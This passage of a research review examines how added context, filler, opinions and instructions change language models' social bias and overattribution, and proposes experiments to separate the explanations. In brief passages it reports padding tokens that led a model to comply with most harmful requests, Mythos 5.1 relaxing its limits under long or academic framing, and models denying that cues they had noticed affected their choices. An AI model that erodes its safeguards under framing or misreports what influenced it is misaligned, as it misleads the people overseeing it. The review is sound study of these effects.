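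The two studies define attribution bias differently, so Salemi and colleagues' results do not show that context reduces the bias that got worse in the 45-model study. Salemi and colleagues define it as relying unevenly on personal and situational causes, whichever the model neglects. In the intent task, they thought the models paid too little attention to personal causes, so they pointed out the writer's goal. Overattribution, the bias in the 45-model study, is the opposite error, and a model that learned to look harder for personal motives might judge the irritable candidate more harshly.

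Only the theme task is about neglect of the situation, and its gains were smaller, at 1.2 to 5.3 points. Even there, the hint was a summary that the model wrote from the tweet, so it added no facts and could not have supplied a missing cause as the cancelled train does. The summary may have helped the model use what was already in the tweet. Any additional step may also have helped, and the study has no version that tests this by having the model first write something irrelevant. The study's only evidence of bias is wrong classifications, and a model can misread a tweet for many reasons besides attribution.

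The claim that situational causes reduce overattribution currently rests more on plausibility than on experiments. The shared failures in *Talent or Luck?* are evidence against it, since they made models blame the people more. But those prompts left the models to infer that the task was hard, and an explicit cause, like the train, might work better.

### Filler and stereotyped description

The best evidence that the kind of detail matters comes from comparing additions with the same form but different content. In *ImplicitBBQ*, sentences about a blue pen barely reduced the open models' caution, but sentences about traits such as wrinkles reduced it more. Length and sentence structure can't explain that difference. The neutral statements that Sivakumar and colleagues added also did almost no harm.

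Irrelevant text can still cause errors. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, gave Llama 2 70B arithmetic problems with one irrelevant sentence. In one problem about how much candy Mary has, the extra sentence was that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. The model included the books in its equation and answered 328 pieces of candy instead of 25. Irrelevant sentences generally lowered accuracy, and they lowered it more when they were on the same topic as the problem.

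This model is old, and arithmetic differs from social judgement, but research on bias shows a similar distinction. Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues used long scenarios about the people in the question, and these made models abstain less often. Karvonen and Marks used a careers page about the employer, which widened the racial gaps in hiring.

Neither of these is a stereotyped description of a person, so a supporter of this view would have expected little harm from them. A supporter could respond by dividing filler into text about something else, which is mostly safe, and text about the people or the decision, which can do harm even when it is non-diagnostic. That distinction seems right, but it weakens the view considerably, because a user who describes a situation in detail is mostly writing about the people or the decision.

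### A stated opinion and an explicit instruction

*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of a user's opinion with that of an instruction. In the first condition, the user states a belief, such as that abortion is totally justified, and asks a yes-or-no question about it. In the second, the user also asks the model to focus on reasons and evidence that either support or challenge the belief.

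Each question appeared with opposite beliefs and, in the second condition, opposite instructions. A model that ignored the user would therefore match the belief or instruction half the time. These are the shares of matching answers.

| Model | Belief only | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.5% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.3% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 54.3% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.3% | 72.5% |
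| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56.5% | 75.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 51.0% | 67.5% |

The averages are about 52% and 73%. If a share s of a model's answers follows the user and the rest are fixed, the matching share is

(1 + s) / 2,

ignoring the few answers that were neither yes nor no. An average of 52% therefore means that about 4% of answers followed the belief, and 73% means that about 46% followed the instruction. Across the ten topics, the matching share ranged from 43% to 57% for beliefs and from 63% to 84% for instructions. Asking for more reasoning from the models that allow it made no consistent difference.

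Instructions worked even on questions of fact. When models were asked whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, 75% of answers matched the instruction. Some models justified a "no" by citing curved surfaces, where the rule fails.

Not all of this should be treated as bias. A user who asks for evidence against a view may want the model to argue a case, and "no" is then a reasonable way to begin. The experiment also used only 20 belief statements, which each model saw many times in slightly different prompts. Adas and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of belief in four topics, but their tests treat repeated answers to the same prompt as independent.

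The questions were also about familiar subjects, on which models have firm answers from training, so the manager's opinion may influence the model more in the interview prompt than opinions about abortion or gravity did here. Opinions had a large effect on the older Llama 2 70B. Weston and Sukhbaatar asked it trivia questions, and its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 62.8% when they added a comment in which the user suggested or rejected an answer but admitted to being unsure.

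The difference between the two conditions is still useful for interpreting the 45-model study, where Level 2 both added facts and restated the directive. If instructions change answers much more than stated beliefs do, the restated directive is at least as likely as the situational context to explain the Level 2 result. In their later levels, though, Knipper and colleagues asked for care and fairness, which is very different from asking a model to take a side.

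### Removing detail before the model answers

If some kinds of detail do harm, one remedy is to remove them. Weston and Sukhbaatar's System 2 Attention does this in two steps. The model first rewrites the user's prompt, keeping the question and the useful information but leaving out opinions and irrelevant text. It then answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the original. The name comes from the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2).

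These are the results for the trivia questions with a user's comment.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original prompt with the comment | 62.8% |
| Original prompt plus a request for an unbiased answer | 71.7% |
| Rewritten prompt alongside the original | 74.5% |
| Rewritten prompt only | 80.3% |
| Question that never had a comment | 82.0% |

Rewriting the prompt recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but only when the original text was removed. When both versions were included, the opinion removed in the rewrite still influenced the model's answers. Asking for an unbiased answer helped less, and after a wrong suggestion the model was right only 38% of the time. Rewriting also raised accuracy on the arithmetic problems with on-topic distractions from 51.7% to 61.3%.

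These results suggest that a model that can't ignore a misleading detail can still be trusted to find and delete it, at least in obvious cases. Deciding whether a sentence is an opinion seems to be easier than answering a question without being influenced by that sentence. The Phi-4 models showed a similar gap between recognising an unanswerable question and declining to answer it.

Deleting a detail can hurt accuracy when the detail is useful. Some of the users' suggestions in the trivia test were correct, and they helped. When the prompt kept a correct suggestion and asked for an unbiased answer, the model was right 92% of the time. Removing the suggestion lowered accuracy by roughly ten points, to about the level when the user had said nothing. On the other questions, removing the suggestion improved accuracy by much more than that.

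In the interview example, the trade-off from filtering could be worse. Removing the office, the diary and the manager's opinion should do no harm. But a filter that keeps only what bears on the candidate's fitness for the job might also delete the cancelled train, and the correct estimate from the remaining text would rise from 18% to 40%. If it deleted the former managers' reports as hearsay, the estimate would fall from 77% to 40%. A filter that removes opinions might also remove the word "irritable", which is the manager's interpretation of a sigh and some short answers. It is debatable whether removing that word would debias the question or destroy it.

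Blinding, a narrower version of the same remedy, removes only the details that directly reveal a person's group. It avoids having to judge the relevance of each sentence, but other details can still reveal the group, as college names did in Karvonen and Marks's anonymous résumés. Deleting every such clue would mean deleting much of a person's education and work history.

Blinding can also remove a situational cause. Suppose the candidate gave short answers because a hearing aid had stopped working. A program that deletes every mention of disability would delete this explanation, leaving the model with only the short answers.

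## Tests that would separate the explanations

The five explanations predict different effects from particular sentences on a model's answers, so a researcher could compare them by adding one sentence at a time to the same prompt. Nobody seems to have published such a test. But there is some evidence on whether length alone does harm, whether reasoning protects a model, and whether the newest models have the problem at all, which would all affect the test's design.

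### What each explanation predicts

The interview question needs to change first, because asking the candidate what is wrong is a form of abstention. A shift from that answer to "poor fit" could mean that the model has become less cautious or that it judges the candidate more harshly. The manager could instead ask whether the candidate is bad-tempered or was just having a bad day. "Bad-tempered" is the biased answer, and "bad day" is a definite answer in the other direction. The researcher can include or leave out a third option, "cannot tell".

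The first four columns of the table show how an addition should change the share of "bad-tempered" answers compared with the bare prompt. Each addition is the same length and either describes the office (neutral filler), repeats that the candidate is irritable, mentions the cancelled train, or mentions that the candidate is 61 and carries a paper diary. The last column shows what should happen to any harm from added detail when the prompt offers "cannot tell" as an answer.

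| Explanation | Neutral filler | Repeated cue | Situational cause | Personal detail | "Cannot tell" offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the cue | Slight fall | Large rise | Slight fall | Slight fall | Harm remains |
| Too much weight on stereotypes | No change | Small rise | Fall, but too small | Rise if it fits the stereotype | Harm remains |
| Lost caution | Rise | Little change | Little change | Rise | Much of the harm disappears |
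| Instability | No net change | No net change | No net change | No net change | No net harm to remove |
| Context usually helps | No change | Small rise | Large fall | Rise only if it seems relevant | Little harm to remove |
| **Main conflict** | Attention v. caution | Attention v. caution | Context helps v. attention | Attention v. stereotypes | Caution v. attention and stereotypes |

No single column separates all five explanations, and some predictions depend on the exact wording. The caution view, for example, predicts harm from a description of the office but not from a history of the grocery chain, so a good test would include both.

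A researcher can also emphasise the cue by either repeating the word "irritable" or mentioning a sigh. Repetition adds no new evidence, so it should have little effect on a model that overweights evidence. The sigh should have more effect, because it looks like further evidence that the candidate is bad-tempered. In the simplest version of the attention view, repeating the word should increase bias at least as much as mentioning the sigh.

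Existing results already cast some doubt on the prediction for "cannot tell". BBQ questions include that option, and models still abstained less often when researchers expanded the questions or replaced group labels with traits. Offering the option evidently doesn't restore all of a model's caution, although it might restore some.

### Whether length alone does harm

Du, Tian and colleagues tested the effect of length while keeping the necessary information fixed. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), they took arithmetic, general-knowledge and programming problems and put up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant essays between the facts of each problem and the question. At the greatest length, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

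The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which still lowered accuracy, though usually by less. Finally, they blocked the model from attending to the filler. Llama's accuracy on the general-knowledge questions was 62.8% without filler, and it still fell by 11.3 percentage points with 3,750 hidden tokens and by 21.1 points with 30,000.

Hidden tokens receive no attention, so dilution can't explain this loss, and length can do harm in another way. Du, Tian and colleagues connect the loss to where facts and questions appear in training, which may give models less practice at using facts far from the question.

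However, the experiment did not measure bias, and even 3,750 tokens is far more than a few sentences about an interview. Scores also fell much less for two of the three commercial models. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 1 point on general knowledge and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9. Claude lost 67.6, but its figures look unreliable because the paper gives identical results for it on two different tasks and calls the model Claude 3.5 in one place and Claude 3.7 in another.

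*Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) measured bias with up to 128 padding tokens placed before BBQ questions. Programs add these meaningless tokens to make prompts the same length when processing several at once. They normally hide the tokens from the model, but the researchers left them visible.

Padding affected Llama-3.1-8B irregularly. Age bias tended to fall as the padding grew. On ambiguous questions about physical appearance, bias rose as padding increased to 16 tokens, then fell. On the question about the grandson and grandfather booking a taxi, the model named the grandfather without padding, abstained with one or two tokens, and named the grandson with 16.

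This looks like instability, but padding also weakened another kind of trained caution. The same model refused most harmful requests when given fewer than 32 padding tokens, but complied with 77.5% of them when given 128. These results don't show that ordinary filler has the same effect, because models do not normally process padding. An older Llama model produced gibberish after only 16 padding tokens.

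Content clearly matters when a sentence favours one answer. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave models the same choice with matched cues in opposite directions. One cue was that a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour old people, and its counterpart named people who are not old. In one set of BBQ questions about age, DeepSeek V3.2 chose a particular group 47% of the time without a cue, 2% with one version and 95% with the other. The two versions were almost the same length, so length can't explain their opposite effects.

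Across all their BBQ comparisons, adding a cue moved the models' choices by an average of 17.7 percentage points, while rerunning the same prompt moved them by 1.7. But most of these cues recommend an answer, so they resemble opinions or instructions more than descriptions. The researchers also removed BBQ's "unknown" option, which forced models to guess when they might have abstained, and such guesses may be especially easy to move.

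At Level 5 of the 45-model study, Knipper and colleagues added truthful facts about each scenario and tried to avoid any that might strengthen or weaken the bias. The overattribution score fell by only 0.8 points from Level 4. If prompt length were the main problem, the added text should have done more harm, unless the Level 4 prompts were already so long that a little more made no difference.

### Whether reasoning helps

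A model that reasons before answering could notice that a sigh is weak evidence about someone's character, or it could use the sigh to argue against the candidate.

On BBQ, reasoning models tend to do better when the text contains enough information to answer the question and worse when it doesn't. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared three ordinary models with versions that learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The arrows point from each ordinary model to its reasoning version.

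| Model | Correct, ambiguous | Bias score, ambiguous | Correct, settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 92.9% → 84.3% | 3.4 → 6.6 | 83.6% → 86.2% |
| Llama 8B | 80.0% → 78.9% | 7.1 → 7.9 | 87.7% → 90.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 98.7% → 91.7% | 1.0 → 5.2 | 89.7% → 95.4% |

The reasoning versions seem to have become less cautious rather than more prejudiced. The larger Qwen model's bias score rose fivefold in the reasoning version, apparently because that version guessed more often. If the score uses the same formula as in *ImplicitBBQ* and all the wrong answers were guesses, about 88% of the ordinary version's guesses followed the stereotype, compared with 81% of the reasoning version's. In the other two pairs, the proportion hardly changed.

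*Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with better accuracy on settled questions but no general reduction in bias. OpenAI's o1 was more susceptible to bias than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. Neither comparison isolates reasoning, because the models also differ in their other training. For example, training a model on another model's worked solutions may undo some of its earlier fairness training.

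The 45-model study's results on overattribution are mixed. The study includes six reasoning models built this way that have an ordinary counterpart of the same family and size. All six resisted framing better than their counterparts, by an average of 26 points, but only three did better on overattribution, where the six scored an average of 5 points lower. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.656 on overattribution, compared with 0.733 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.894 for GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models.

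The difference makes sense, because a model can calculate its way out of a framing effect but can't calculate the cause of a bad mood. But these scores are averages over all five prompt levels, so they don't show whether reasoning makes added detail more or less harmful.

Blandfort and colleagues came closer to testing that by switching reasoning on and off in the same models, or asking models without this setting to think step by step. Besides BBQ, they used a task in which the model chooses which of two groups to save from death. Reasoning reduced the influence of emotional appeals, user preferences and role-play by an average of 65% on that task, but by only 5% to 26% on BBQ.

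Reasoning had the opposite effect when the prompt included three examples that favoured one group. It increased the examples' influence by 223% on the life-saving task and 251% on BBQ. The models often treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule and tried to follow it, but they rejected social pressure as a bad reason to choose someone.

A reasoning model may therefore resist the manager's opinion but take the sigh as a clue. This would be a problem if the manager mentioned the sigh only because it happened. In *ImplicitBBQ*, models behaved as if a mention of wrinkles were a clue, and step-by-step reasoning restored only some of their caution. In the hiring experiment, however, a sentence or two of reasoning removed the racial gap that Meta's description had caused in three commercial models.

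Emotional context can also strongly affect a model that reasons. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B choices between a sure sum and a gamble. With reasoning on and no emotion in the prompt, the model nearly always took the option with the higher average return. When the prompt made it simulate even mild fear, it never gambled. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes models more rational but also more responsive to emotional prompts.

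These prompts told the model to simulate a feeling, so they were partly instructions. In the paper's example, the model works out that gambling has the higher expected value but avoids it because the user wants it to show fear. A manager who describes a tense interview makes no such request, so emotional detail may be less dangerous than the experiment makes it look.

Only a comparison of a model's answers with and without a detail can show whether the detail influenced them. Asking the model is not enough. Some of the cues used by Blandfort and colleagues backfired, moving answers away from the option they favoured. In a follow-up on cases where this effect was statistically significant, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice 78% of the time.

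### Whether the newest models have the problem

Some leading models now show almost no social bias on short questions. Anthropic's system card from September 2026 gives bias scores on ambiguous BBQ questions of 0.03% for Mythos 5.1, 0.02% for Opus 5, 0.10% for Mythos 5 and 0.55% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic ran this test without a system prompt, and with reasoning switched off in models that allow it.

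Those results are encouraging for short questions, but they don't measure the effect of a detailed description. Phi-4 also did well on the original BBQ items but not on the long scenarios. If fairness training works only on familiar prompts, we would expect near-perfect scores on a well-known test.

The same system card shows that context can weaken another kind of trained caution in a strong model. Anthropic's reviewers found that, in long conversations about a harmful request, Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as a violent extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. Both findings involve persuasive framing rather than neutral details, and they concern harm rather than bias.

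Blandfort and colleagues found that one-sentence cues still shifted the choices of fairly recent models considerably, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. When GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning, 73% of its significant shifts on BBQ were away from the option the cue favoured. A model that responds this way could look less biased after a stereotyped remark and more biased after a request for fairness.

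The evidence on overattribution is older. The newest commercial models in the 45-model study are from the generation of GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nobody seems to have published overattribution scores at different levels of detail for Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.2, or for the latest flagship models from OpenAI and Google. Researchers have tested how rewording affects GPT-6 Luna's ratings of places, but not how added situational detail affects them.

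So it is unknown whether overattribution scores would also fall in a model in use today. Models differed widely in earlier tests, which makes it risky to guess from the average.

### An experiment that could decide

The main factor in a deciding experiment would be the added text, in seven versions:

- none
- off-topic filler, such as the history of the grocery chain
- neutral scene-setting, such as the office and the time of day
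- the cue repeated in the same words
- a new sign of irritability, such as the sigh
- a situational cause, such as the cancelled train
- a non-diagnostic personal detail that fits a stereotype, such as the paper diary.

All the additions would have the same token count and position in the prompt. The question and instructions would stay identical, just as Kumar and colleagues kept their target sentence fixed while changing what came before it. Before any model is tested, people who don't know the study's purpose would rate whether each addition is evidence for either answer. Those ratings would determine which kinds of addition count as harmful.

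Three more factors would each have two settings: whether the candidate is irritable or calm, whether the prompt offers "cannot tell" as an answer, and whether the model reasons before answering. That makes 7 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 56 prompts for each story. Varying temperature is less necessary, because Basu and Chakraborty found that the direction of their context effects stayed the same across temperatures.

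The test needs a calm candidate to show whether the cue is involved. Suppose that describing the office raises "bad-tempered" answers by 12 points for an irritable candidate. If it also raises them by 12 points for a calm one, the description has made the model harsher towards everybody. If it raises them by only 1 point for the calm candidate, the description has made the cue more influential.

The experiment would need many separate stories rather than a few templates filled in many ways. With 400 stories and five responses to each prompt, it would collect 112,000 responses per model. The 45-model study collected 2.8 million responses, which would be enough to run this experiment on 25 models. Writing the 400 stories and six additions for each would take the most work.

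Using more stories makes the estimates more precise. Suppose the change caused by an addition varies across stories with a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error of the average change is then 7.8 points with 20 stories and 1.75 points with 400. Comparing irritable and calm candidates means taking the difference between two such averages, so with 400 stories its standard error is about 2.5 points if the two are independent. A true effect of 14 points would be obvious, and one of 5 points would be borderline.

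### Counting four kinds of answer

A single bias score may not distinguish a model that guesses more from one that stereotypes more. The formula in *ImplicitBBQ*, which *MASCRDM* (2026) also uses, has this problem. On a scale up to 100, a model that guesses on 10% of questions and follows the stereotype in every guess scores 10, and so does a model that guesses on every question and follows the stereotype 55% of the time.

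The bias resistance score has the same weakness. The numbers in the table below are invented and are percentages of responses, except in the last column. The candidate is irritable, and the prompt offers "cannot tell" as an answer.

| Invented result | Bad-tempered | Bad day | Cannot tell | Unrelated | Resistance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Detail weakens caution | 42 | 42 | 6 | 10 | 0.58 |
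| Detail makes the judgement harsher | 42 | 18 | 30 | 10 | 0.58 |
| Detail only keeps the model on topic | 33 | 33 | 33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Detail makes answers unstable | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0.70 |

Weaker caution and harsher judgement give the same resistance score, but the separate counts distinguish them. To detect instability, the researchers would also have to count how many individual answers change when they add context and compare that with how many change when they run the same prompt twice. If 25% change with the added context and 8% change without it, the context has a real effect even though the totals are the same.

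Harsher judgement could still come from attention to the cue or from giving stereotypes too much weight. The next table gives hypothetical percentages of "bad-tempered" answers that would help distinguish these two explanations from each other and from the view that context usually helps.

| Added text | Favours attention | Favours stereotypes | Favours context helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 30 |
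| "Irritable" repeated | 45 | 32 | 32 |
| Sigh | 40 | 45 | 33 |
| Cancelled train | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Paper diary | 28 | 38 | 30 |

Real results would probably be messier than this. One model could fit the attention column and another the stereotype column, and the sigh could raise "bad-tempered" answers under either explanation. The repeated word and the diary would be the most useful rows, because the two explanations predict clearly different results for them.

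### Changing the model's calculation

In open models, researchers could also test the attention view directly. They would measure the model's attention to "irritable" in the bare prompt, then reduce its attention to that word in the fuller prompt to the same level. Suppose the fuller prompt had raised "bad-tempered" answers from 30% to 42%. A fall back to about 31% would support the attention view, while a result of 41% would count strongly against it. As a control, they would need to make equal reductions for many random sets of other words, because the choice of random set made a large difference in Alam's audit of attention heads.

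Testing the caution view requires a different intervention. CogBias, the study that ran each item with and without its bias trigger, offers a partial template. Huang and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it. They recorded the activations at the last token and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The probe was correct 97.8% of the time on average.

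That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paired prompts had the same structure but different words, so the probe may have detected the wording rather than bias. Changing the activations gave better evidence. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the biased direction, the share of biased responses fell by 26% to 32%.

To test whether detail weakens caution in the interview stories, researchers could use separate stories, with the same instructions, to find the average difference in activations between unanswerable questions on which the model abstains and similar ones on which it guesses. If detail does weaken caution, the activations for fuller interview prompts should lie further towards guessing than those for the bare prompt. Moving them back to the bare prompt's position should raise "cannot tell" answers from 6% to about 30%, without making "bad day"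 more common than "bad-tempered".

This would have to be done separately for each model, because the bias directions in Llama and Qwen were almost unrelated. It would also need a check for general damage, because a model that can no longer follow the story might choose "cannot tell" for that reason alone. In CogBias, the intervention had little effect on Llama's other abilities, but the one for judgement biases lowered Qwen's benchmark scores by up to 19 points.

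To test whether fairness training created the caution, researchers could give the same prompts to versions of one model from before and after that training. Even a successful intervention would not settle that question. The comparison is possible with open models such as OLMo 2, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. If fairness training did create the caution, the earlier version should start with little of it, so added detail should reduce its "cannot tell" answers much less than the later version's.
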